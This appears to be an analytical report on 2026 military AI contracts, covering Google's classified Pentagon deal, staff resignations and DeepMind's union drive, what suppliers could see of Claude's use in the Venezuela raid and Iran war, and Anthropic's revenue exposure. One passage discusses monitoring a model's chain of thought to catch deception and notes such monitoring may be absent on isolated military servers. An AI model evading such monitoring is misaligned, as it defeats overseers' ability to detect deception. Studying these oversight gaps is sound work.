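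Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, as an amendment to its existing Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The full text is not public, and most of what is known about the terms comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarizes that report.

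The Pentagon is allowed to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Google and the Pentagon agree that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and that it "should not" be used for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording creates no obligation Google could enforce. Read literally, the condition about human oversight may also apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would make mass surveillance of Americans acceptable if a person supervised it.

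The agreement gives Google no right to control or block the government's lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI reads this to mean that Google must remove any safeguard that prevents the Pentagon from doing something lawful.

OpenAI, by contrast, claimed "full discretion" over its safeguards, and its published contract text seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for some kinds of domestic surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautions that OpenAI published a smaller part of its contract and that other clauses may undermine its assurances.

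These terms are nearly the opposite of what the leverage prediction implies. Google's safety staff may well get more work from the Pentagon, but some of it will be loosening filters at the customer's request.

A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously did not expect Gemini to control weapons soon, because such models are too slow and too large to run inside a drone. The researcher worried more about precedent, since Google would find it hard to tighten the terms after more capable models arrived.

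### How management answered

Before the signing, senior managers told Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept an all-lawful-uses clause. He wrote a memo predicting that the leaders would accept it, citing Google's government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases, and its record of complying when less was at stake. As far as he could tell, he convinced none of the managers.

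Google never announced the agreement to its staff. Turner learned of it shortly before midnight from a group chat on Signal. On Tuesday Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued in a memo to employees that working with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). The anonymous researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement, which many colleagues still hadn't heard about. Google told the press it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

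Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the company's AI principles had not changed. That claim is hard to defend, because he had co-written the 2025 post in which Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance. He had a better argument for staying involved. He had once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis came to think that a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that he could achieve more by having a say in decisions himself. Turner replies that Hassabis had a say throughout the negotiations, yet the employees got no binding term. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

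Google's management did turn down one military project when it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. Turner welcomes this but explains that such a review can do little about the classified agreement. Reviewers can weigh the benefits and harms of a drone contract because they know its purpose, but under an all-lawful-uses clause they approve the sale without knowing what the military will do with the model.

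### Resignations and the union drive

Few people quit over the agreements. By March, Fortune had counted at least one person who quit OpenAI, Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work. Turner left Google because he could not continue in good conscience after it signed. By the summer he knew of only one other person who had done the same, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, who said that management had "lost its moral compass".

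More staff left in the autumn. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electrical grids, resigned in October over Google's Pentagon contract, though its cloud contract with Israel had first made her doubt the company. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to helping build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several other tech workers who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were leaving.

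Dean's departure in August is poor evidence of protest. Turner credits him with honoring his 2018 pledge but admits that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. Other prominent researchers left at the same time, and Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes more ordinary troubles at the laboratory.

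In May 2026, DeepMind's staff in London asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, in an attempt to gain more lasting power than a letter could give them. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reports that they demanded, among other things, that Google end the American and Israeli militaries' use of its AI and restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance. Google declined to recognize the unions but offered talks through ACAS, a British conciliation service. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union later complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

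On November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles such disputes, to order a ballot with a result binding on Google. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 employees would qualify for membership. By December 1 supporters expected a vote soon, and Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) put the number of eligible employees at 1,200. Supporters want a contractual right to refuse work on projects they consider unethical.

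Such a right would matter more than any of the letters, because an employee could use it without resigning. But even after a successful ballot, Google would have to agree to the clause. The clause would also do little about work on a general-purpose model, because an engineer who improves Gemini's reasoning for everyone also improves it for the Pentagon and can hardly refuse only the military part.

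### Why staff had less influence in 2026

Staff can influence a company because they are expensive and slow to replace, and because their objections embarrass it in front of customers and recruits. In 2018 both pressures worked on Google. Giving in cost it a fairly small amount of military revenue, and it kept a loyal workforce.

By 2026 Google could lose much more by giving in to its staff. Anthropic's exclusion had shown that a company that refused the clause might also lose other government work and customers among defense contractors. Refusing would have achieved less, too. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms, Nolan reports, so the Pentagon could have managed without Google. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed limits and that xAI would still have supplied its models. He hoped that Google would refuse anyway and that its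 refusal would encourage others.

Layoffs weakened employees' threat to resign. Laura Nolan said that layoffs had made organizing harder, and that companies think AI may be able to replace engineers. Even so, more than 4,500 Google employees petitioned Pichai in July for better protection against layoffs, according to NDTV's *Amid Google's AI Push, 4,500 Employees Write To Sundar Pichai Over Layoffs*. The April letter on classified work had about 1,000 signatures by early May. A union organized the larger petition, which probably helped it gather signatures, but the gap still suggests that many employees either accepted the Pentagon's business or cared less about it than about their own jobs.

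Secrecy is a more convincing explanation. Employees can't protest against a contract they haven't heard of, and many at Google heard of this one only after it was signed, if at all. Security clearances will make this worse. The few people with clearances may learn how the military uses a model, but they can't tell the colleagues who would object. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind staff in London also complained in November about legally binding limits on what they may say in public. Those complaints concern AI in general, so they are not evidence that defense business caused the limits.

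War muted staff protest less than predicted. "We Will Not Be Divided" grew from 666 signatures on February 28, around the start of the Iran war, to nearly 900 by March 10. The April letter came while the war was still influencing court decisions. Military action also gave the protesters arguments. In February Turner reminded colleagues that the Pentagon considered its attacks on boats near Venezuela lawful, though they had killed more than 150 people, and asked what a promise of lawful use was worth. Staff might react differently to a war in which Americans felt directly threatened.

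Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration partly explains the silence among senior people. One of his examples is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was not selling models to the Pentagon. At its Paris conference in February, members voted almost unanimously, by a show of hands, for a statement supporting Anthropic. The leadership promised a formal poll, but Turner says it never held one or made a statement. Its reasons may have been practical, since the deadline was two days away. If fear did play a part, companies and researchers may keep quiet even when they have no defense contract to lose, which makes it harder to attribute the silence of defense contractors to their contracts.

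Public embarrassment still swayed OpenAI, which depends heavily on consumers. Altman publicly apologized for the original deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic". Google drew much less criticism, even though its terms were weaker. The anonymous DeepMind researcher suspected Google hoped people had moved on after the uproar over OpenAI.

### What safety staff could and could not do

Nearly all of this protest came from people acting as employees, some of whom happened to work on safety. Turner was a safety researcher, but he had no more authority over the contract than an engineer who worked on advertising. OpenAI said that safety researchers would be involved in its classified deployment, but the reported terms of Google's agreement don't mention them.

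In 25 pages of contract language and rules, Turner proposed a formal seven-person body to review contracts. The chief scientist would appoint its members, two of them from Google's cloud business. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but each instance would have to be disclosed in a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees. The proposal also included auditing that respected military secrecy. Turner says that a leading legal expert on the use of AI in warfare called the proposal "actually pretty good" and suggested improvements.

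Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy officials evaluate the proposal. They passed Turner to members of their teams, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Google signed before Turner got an answer. The Pentagon would probably have rejected the proposed limits on use, but Google could have set up the review body without asking the Pentagon, because it concerned only how the company made its own decisions.

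Turner also raised an objection from his professional work. Safety researchers at DeepMind hope to catch a deceptive model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. That requires trained people with access to the text. Turner expects Gemini to run on isolated military servers where, by default, nobody will do this monitoring. His account of the servers is partly a guess, and the military could train its own staff. Still, such monitoring would be an obvious condition for safety staff to demand before a deployment, and Google had given them no power to demand it.

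## What AI suppliers could see and stop in wartime

Turner expected that nobody would monitor Gemini's reasoning on isolated military servers. Anthropic has had a similar problem since 2024, when American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude through contractors. A safety team can only influence uses it knows about. The American raid on Venezuela in January 2026, the Iran war that began the next month, and an earlier dispute between Microsoft and the Israeli military made it clearer how much a supplier can know about military uses of its products and what it can do about them.

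### The raid in Venezuela

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York. Six weeks later, Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said that the military had used Claude during the operation, not just to prepare for it. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel did.

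Claude's role in the raid is still unknown. The *Wall Street Journal* found that the military had access to Claude through Palantir but could not establish how the military used it, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) reports that court papers list Claude's ordinary classified work as processing documents, summarizing threat assessments and translating intercepted material. Any of these could help plan a raid.

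How Anthropic found out is also disputed. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive *whether* the military had used Claude in the raid. The *Journal*'s sources said that an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart *how* Claude had been used, which suggests that the employee already knew something. Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company had discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". These accounts may be compatible, since an Anthropic employee could have asked what seemed a technical question and the Palantir executive could have heard a complaint. Fortune (2026), citing The Hill, reports that the executive did take it as disapproval.

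Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* quoted a source in February who said that Anthropic "has visibility into classified and unclassified usage" and was confident that the military had followed the company's policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, which seems to conflict with the source's claim. Perhaps the source meant that Palantir kept Anthropic informed. If so, Anthropic was relying on a company that had its own business with the Pentagon to protect.

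The Pentagon took the reported question badly. An official told Axios that it "caused real concerns" because it implied that Anthropic might not approve of the raid. Hegseth raised it when he met Amodei on February 24 and said he would not let any company object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Michael then cited the question in his memorandum as a sign of Anthropic's hostility, though in the same sentence he described the use as "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service". He was therefore objecting to the question itself rather than accusing Anthropic of enforcing a red line.

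The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in controlling such conversations, since even confirming that a secret operation used a particular product reveals something about the operation. It could reasonably have told Anthropic to send questions through staff with clearances. But the executive may only have been asking whether Claude could do the job, which safety staff are supposed to ask. A supplier that cannot observe its model has to ask somebody, and other suppliers have now seen the Pentagon use a question as grounds for excluding a company.

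### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) collects the press reports about Claude's part in the campaign, some of which are better supported than others.

The best-supported fact is that Claude stayed in use on Palantir's systems after the ban. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said on March 12 that his company was "still using" Claude. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that humans made the final decisions.

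Claude's role there is less certain. Several news organizations, relying at least partly on unnamed sources, reported that Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used it within Maven for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The number of separate reports makes this likely. But "target identification" could mean summarizing what analysts already know about a building or proposing a list of buildings to bomb. It is unclear from the reports which of these Claude did, or how carefully officers checked the results.

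The ban gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so accounts that present the continued use as a breach are misleading. Abiri says the delay arose because the military had integrated Claude too deeply to remove it at once.

Anthropic could not have ended this use, since it cannot shut down a model it has delivered. It also learned little from the war. It does not supervise the Pentagon's tests of its models and responds to whatever feedback officials choose to give. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over its restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers. Such feedback is not much use to safety staff, who need to hear about failures. The leverage prediction depends on military buyers reporting failures to the people who can fix them.

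On its commercial service, by contrast, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that the company disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. Anthropic apparently knew more about that attempt than about how the American military was choosing targets in Iran.

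A model on a classified network keeps one safeguard, its training to refuse some requests. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a statement of the values it wants the model to have. The document compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri goes further than Anthropic's statement, concluding that the constitution does not govern military versions at all. Outsiders cannot tell which of these values Anthropic trained into the military versions.

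### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an airstrike destroyed a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International said the strike killed 156 people, including 120 children, and called it an unlawful American attack. Human Rights Watch said investigators should treat it as a possible war crime.

In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike. He said Anthropic did not know, and that such a use would not have crossed its red lines.

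The evidence for Claude's involvement is circumstantial. Central Command was reportedly using Claude to identify targets, and the strike came at the start of that campaign. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that Claude processed anything about the school. Even if Claude did, the fatal error could have come from an old map or an officer's decision. The military is in the best position to find out what happened.

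More than three months after the strike, Anthropic still could not say whether Claude had played a part. When an airliner crashes, the manufacturer normally helps investigators understand the aircraft and learns what to fix. Anthropic apparently had no such role. If Claude did contribute to the error, its developers may be unable to correct the fault in later models.

Amodei was right about the red lines, which allowed Claude to suggest a target as long as an officer made the decision. Even if Anthropic had seen the whole operation and had an enforceable contract, it could still have had no grounds to object.

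A critic could reply that Anthropic drew its red line in the wrong place. An officer who has to approve many suggestions in an hour may barely look at each one, which makes the human decision a formality. Anthropic cannot tell how often this happens. But a supplier that banned all help with targeting would have to give up much military intelligence work, where the same analysis can also keep a bomb away from a school. Abiri thinks no company should settle this, and calls the use of AI to identify bombing targets "a question for legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics". That seems right in principle, but it leaves open what a supplier should do while legislatures have set few limits.

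### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance archive

In August 2025, the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to the *Guardian*, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

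In May 2025, after employee protests and earlier press reports, Microsoft announced that a first review of its business with the Israeli military had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

After the *Guardian*'s report, Microsoft began a second review with an outside law firm. Microsoft promises customers that it will not read their content in such an investigation, so the reviewers used the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that these records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account and included information about the Israeli defense ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of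 the ministry's subscriptions, citing its rule against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Records like these can be revealing even without the customer's data. To bill a customer, a cloud company has to know how much storage the customer uses, in which country, and which paid services it runs. The company's employee emails may also show what the customer wanted the system for. These records don't prove what the files contain, since a huge archive of recordings could be innocent, but they can confirm or undermine a specific allegation.

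Microsoft was able to check the allegation, but someone outside the company had to raise it first. Smith credited the *Guardian* with sources who had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

It could act on the story because it ran the service in its own data centers and could disable a subscription without the customer's help. The customer was also a foreign government's ministry, which could not exclude it from American government business as the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Employees and journalists had made inaction embarrassing. None of these reasons involved AI safety staff, so the episode is evidence of what a supplier can do, but not of the influence that the leverage prediction describes.

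Microsoft's decision to end its part in the surveillance probably had a modest practical effect, and the surveillance may have continued. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the original story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An unnamed Israeli security official said the decision did not damage the army's capabilities.

### Why Microsoft could do more than Anthropic

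| | Venezuela, January 2026 | Iran, from February 2026 | Israel, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment route | Claude, reportedly through Palantir | Claude inside Palantir's Maven | Azure, directly from Microsoft |
| Secrecy | Secret operation; role of Claude undisclosed | Classified systems; general use confirmed | Secret content on a commercial cloud |
| Supplier's source of information | Disputed; possibly a question to Palantir | Feedback the Pentagon chose to give | Journalists, then Microsoft's own records |
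| Power to withdraw | None over the delivered model | None over the delivered model | Could disable the service |

The deployment route explains most of the difference. A company that runs the computers keeps the records and can switch off the service. Palantir, Amazon or the Pentagon presumably holds any comparable records for Claude. A supplier further from the customer knows even less. The Intercept cites a *New York Times* report from August 2026 about fully autonomous drones whose software ran on Nvidia chips. A chip maker ordinarily isn't told how its customers use its chips.

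Even if Anthropic had records like Microsoft's, they would have helped less, because a request to assess one building looks much like any other request, whereas 200 million hours of audio take up a conspicuous amount of storage. To notice a bad use of a language model, someone usually has to read the prompt or run a classifier on it. OpenAI says it can do this under its Pentagon agreement, which would put it closer to Microsoft's position than to Anthropic's.

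The public learned what it knows about military AI use in Venezuela and Israel from people with inside knowledge who spoke to reporters. Such leaks are a poor basis for safety work because they are rare, tend to come after the damage, and more often reveal dramatic uses than the less noticeable errors that a safety team most needs to know about.

### Would a power to withdraw endanger troops?

The military objects that soldiers may die if a supplier stops a service during an operation. On March 17, Michael told the court in San Francisco that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

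The objection applies even if the supplier means well. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" just by reserving control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. Wei and Shu make a similar argument about bargaining, that once an army has built its routines around one model, the supplier has influence over what the army does just because it could withdraw the model.

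The facts did not support the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off. Michael omitted it from his next declaration, a week later, and government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The Pentagon had also audited Anthropic's technology for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. But this defense works only because Anthropic had no way to shut Claude off. Microsoft had a way to cut off its own services and used it during the war in Gaza.

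Judge Katsas identified a slower way for a supplier to withdraw, by holding back new versions. At the May hearing he said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", so the military would soon need a new version, according to Axios. This power is real but much less dangerous, because the old model keeps working while the military finds a replacement.

The military can also prepare for a loss of service. Wei and Shu propose asking of every system whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew, and they want a fallback ready for when a model is unavailable. An army needs a fallback anyway, since a cyberattack or a software fault can also disable a model. In October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has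 replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, a supplier could withdraw in an orderly way without endangering anyone, though this would not put much pressure on the Pentagon.

A contract could deal with most of the remaining danger by forbidding a supplier to interrupt service during an operation but letting it leave after a notice period. Microsoft was similarly selective. About seven weeks after the *Guardian*'s report, it disabled particular storage and AI services but kept providing cybersecurity.

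A supplier's right to withdraw is of little use if the supplier never learns of a reason to use it. The Pentagon could let a few of the supplier's safety staff, with security clearances, examine serious errors after an operation, without giving them the power to stop the next operation. The objection that a supplier could endanger troops in combat would not apply to such reviews. But the Pentagon's anger over a question that Anthropic reportedly asked after the Maduro raid suggests that it would resist them too.

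## How much the companies depend on defense money

The more a supplier's military business is worth, the more it risks by questioning how the military uses its model. The muting prediction assumes this business is worth enough to make a company careful about what it says. Outsiders can now check this for Anthropic, because the company disclosed its finances when it applied to go public in the autumn of 2026.

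### Anthropic's government sales

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of that quarter's revenue.

The Pentagon would have accounted for a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when the company signed. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so $25 million would have been about 1.8 percent of it. The share has since shrunk because other customers' spending grew fast.

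Government agencies of all kinds provide less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The figure covers contracts with agencies, so it probably leaves out what Palantir and other contractors pay to use Claude in products they sell to the military.

Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation* summarizes court declarations from March 2026. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, said the company would immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. (Recurring revenue is what subscriptions and similar contracts bring in over a year.) He had expected more than $500 million from the whole public sector in 2026.

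Anthropic's total revenue was then running at just over $19 billion a year, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). At its third-quarter 2026 rate, the company would bring in $68 billion a year. The table compares the government figures with the $19 billion and $68 billion rates.

| Annual amount | Share of $19 billion (March 2026) | Share of $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
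|---|---|---|
| Full Pentagon ceiling: $100 million | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts: $150 million | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Expected public sector revenue: $500 million | 2.6% | 0.7% |

These shares would be slightly higher if they were calculated from the money Anthropic keeps. The company counts sales through cloud marketplaces at their gross value, before the cloud provider takes its cut (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). But even if Anthropic's true revenue were half the reported figure, the Pentagon ceiling would be only 0.3 percent of it.

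Anthropic has put larger sums at risk for other reasons. Customers it caught breaking its usage policies or commercial terms accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Those customers are worth at least five times as much as all its government agency contracts. Anthropic may keep many of them, but it warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. It would be odd for a company that accepts this risk to change its position on safety laws for the Pentagon's direct payments.

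### Other suppliers

The 2025 ceiling matters even less to Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, and $100 million a year is 0.03 percent of that. Google also shares a Pentagon cloud contract with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle that has a ceiling of $9 billion over several years. Even if Google received all of it in one year, it would be less than 3 percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Meta, which took in about $164 billion in 2024, had no 2025 agreement. OpenAI is much smaller, but its revenue passed $10 billion in 2025, so $100 million a year would have been less than 1 percent of it.

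Some companies depend on defense much more than the frontier AI companies do. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, got about 65 percent of its $71 billion in 2024 sales from the Pentagon. Palantir got a little over half of its revenue that year from governments, including foreign ones. Either company would have to shrink drastically or become a different business if the Pentagon stopped buying from it, whereas Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon as a customer.

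xAI is the exception among the four companies that signed in 2025, because it now belongs to SpaceX. Deccan Chronicle contrasts Anthropic's prospectus with SpaceX's, in which SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies were critical to its business. If revenue makes companies quieter about safety, SpaceX should be the most reluctant of these companies to support safety rules that the administration opposes. It would be hard to prove that revenue was the reason, however, because Elon Musk has his own political views and has publicly quarreled with the president while holding large government contracts.

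### How large defense income would have to become

There is no agreed level at which a customer becomes important enough to influence a company's politics. Ten percent of revenue is a convenient level for illustration. For Anthropic, 10 percent of $68 billion is $6.8 billion a year, which is 68 times the most it could have earned annually under the 2025 agreement. (If the defense income came on top of the existing $68 billion, it would have to be about $7.6 billion, because the total would grow too.)

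A fall in other income would make the threshold easier to reach. Suppose a large war cut Anthropic's commercial revenue by half, to $34 billion. Defense would then need to bring in about $3.8 billion to make up 10 percent of the new total of $37.8 billion. This is not a forecast, but it shows that a company can become dependent on the military without selling it much more, if it loses other customers.

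The Pentagon could afford either sum. Its budget is about $1 trillion a year, and $6.8 billion is 0.7 percent of that. President Trump has called for $1.5 trillion in 2027. But the Pentagon now buys from many AI companies. If all eight companies that signed the classified-network agreements of May 2026 received $6.8 billion each, the total would be about $54 billion, or 3.6 percent of a $1.5 trillion budget. That is conceivable in a long war, but the military would have to use AI models on a far larger scale. Money budgeted for "AI" or "autonomy" can also go mostly to makers of drones, sensors and computers rather than to the companies that train the models.

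A company becomes more dependent on defense money only if its defense revenue also grows faster than its other revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. The Pentagon would have had to spend $540 million more with Anthropic in the third quarter than in the second to supply a tenth of that increase.

Executives may care more about expected income than current income. Ramasamy said that Anthropic's recurring revenue from the public sector had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company expected this business to reach several billion dollars over the next five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who thought a lasting exclusion would eventually cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and "indirect" contracts. The insiders may have had an interest in a settlement, and the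 article does not give their calculation. But the indirect contracts are important because most of the money at stake would not have come from the Pentagon itself.

### What the designation cost Anthropic

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated the losses in a declaration that The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces at length. His estimate depended on how customers interpreted the government's measures. If they thought they had to stop using Claude only in their Pentagon work, hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk. If they decided that any dealings with Anthropic might endanger their own government contracts, the loss would be much greater. Rao expected defense contractors to take the second view and thought revenue from them and others who relied on the Pentagon could fall by 50 to 100 percent. After adjusting for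 how likely each type of customer was to be this cautious, he put the total at "multiple billions of dollars".

So the Pentagon could threaten several times more of Anthropic's revenue than it supplied, by scaring off customers that wanted to keep the Pentagon's business. An AI company with no military contract could be vulnerable in the same way if enough of its customers were defense contractors.

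Some customers did react. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said that one partner had switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, costing Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million ran into trouble, another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. These cases add up to about $300 million, three times the annual Pentagon ceiling. Most of that was business Anthropic hoped to win, and some may have come back later. More than a hundred corporate customers also asked Anthropic about the consequences of doing business with it.

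None of this is visible in Anthropic's later growth. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* reports that the company's revenue later passed $30 billion, apparently as an annual rate. Revenue grew 144 percent to $11.6 billion in the second quarter, then reached $17 billion in the third. If Rao's "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, for example, the loss would have been less than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year.

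Anthropic's growth doesn't prove that Rao was exaggerating. He was estimating what would happen if the measures stayed in force, and a judge suspended the broadest of them on March 26, less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. Anthropic might also have grown even faster without the dispute. On the other hand, a company asking a court for urgent help has good reason to stress its losses. The growth figures don't measure how much Anthropic lost, but they show that a frontier AI company could survive several months of open conflict with the Pentagon, at least with a court's protection and a product that was selling extremely well.

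The next quarters will be a harder test. The D.C. Circuit upheld the narrower designation on September 25, five days before the third quarter ended, so that quarter's results show almost none of its effect. Anthropic still warns in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the company also warns that the dispute could harm its reputation whoever wins in court, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra protection in their contracts. After what happened in March, this risk is hardly hypothetical, although prospectuses also list unlikely risks, partly to prevent later lawsuits.

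Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter. In its filing, Anthropic attributes part of the slowdown to lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million. That is 24 times what the Pentagon could have paid in the quarter under the 2025 agreement.

### Chips, capital and permission to sell

Hegseth's February ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic endangered Anthropic's supplies as well as its sales. Nvidia sells to the military and also sells Anthropic chips it could not survive without. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), Nvidia would have had to stop selling to Anthropic if it had taken the ban literally. Amazon, whose cloud service Anthropic uses, would also have had to stop serving the company. For a few weeks these suppliers could not be sure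 whether the ban applied to them.

Anthropic also needed investors. By March 2026 it had raised more than $60 billion, while its total revenue since it began selling products was a little over $5 billion. Rao feared a spiral in which losing customers would drive away investors, and the resulting shortage of money would drive away more customers. He said a major investor had told him that the Pentagon was asking the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. That account is secondhand, and the Pentagon had a legitimate reason to find out where Claude was in its supply chain. But a company that was asked about its use of Claude might well start looking for another model.

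The spiral didn't happen, and at the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit. Even with no revenue, that would cover more than two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic's managers could not have known this in March, and according to the muting prediction, fear of such losses makes companies keep quiet.

The government affects AI companies more by controlling what they may sell than by buying from them. In June, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying with the Commerce Department's export order. The order temporarily removed the company's best products from its whole market, which cancelling a Pentagon contract would not do. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors in AI companies should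 have expected this kind of government intervention.

Anthropic also needs official goodwill on China. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the prospectus warns that new American rules could stop the company from serving customers with links to China, and that Beijing could restrict American models in return. Washington's decisions about China may therefore change the size of Anthropic's market even if its military sales stay the same.

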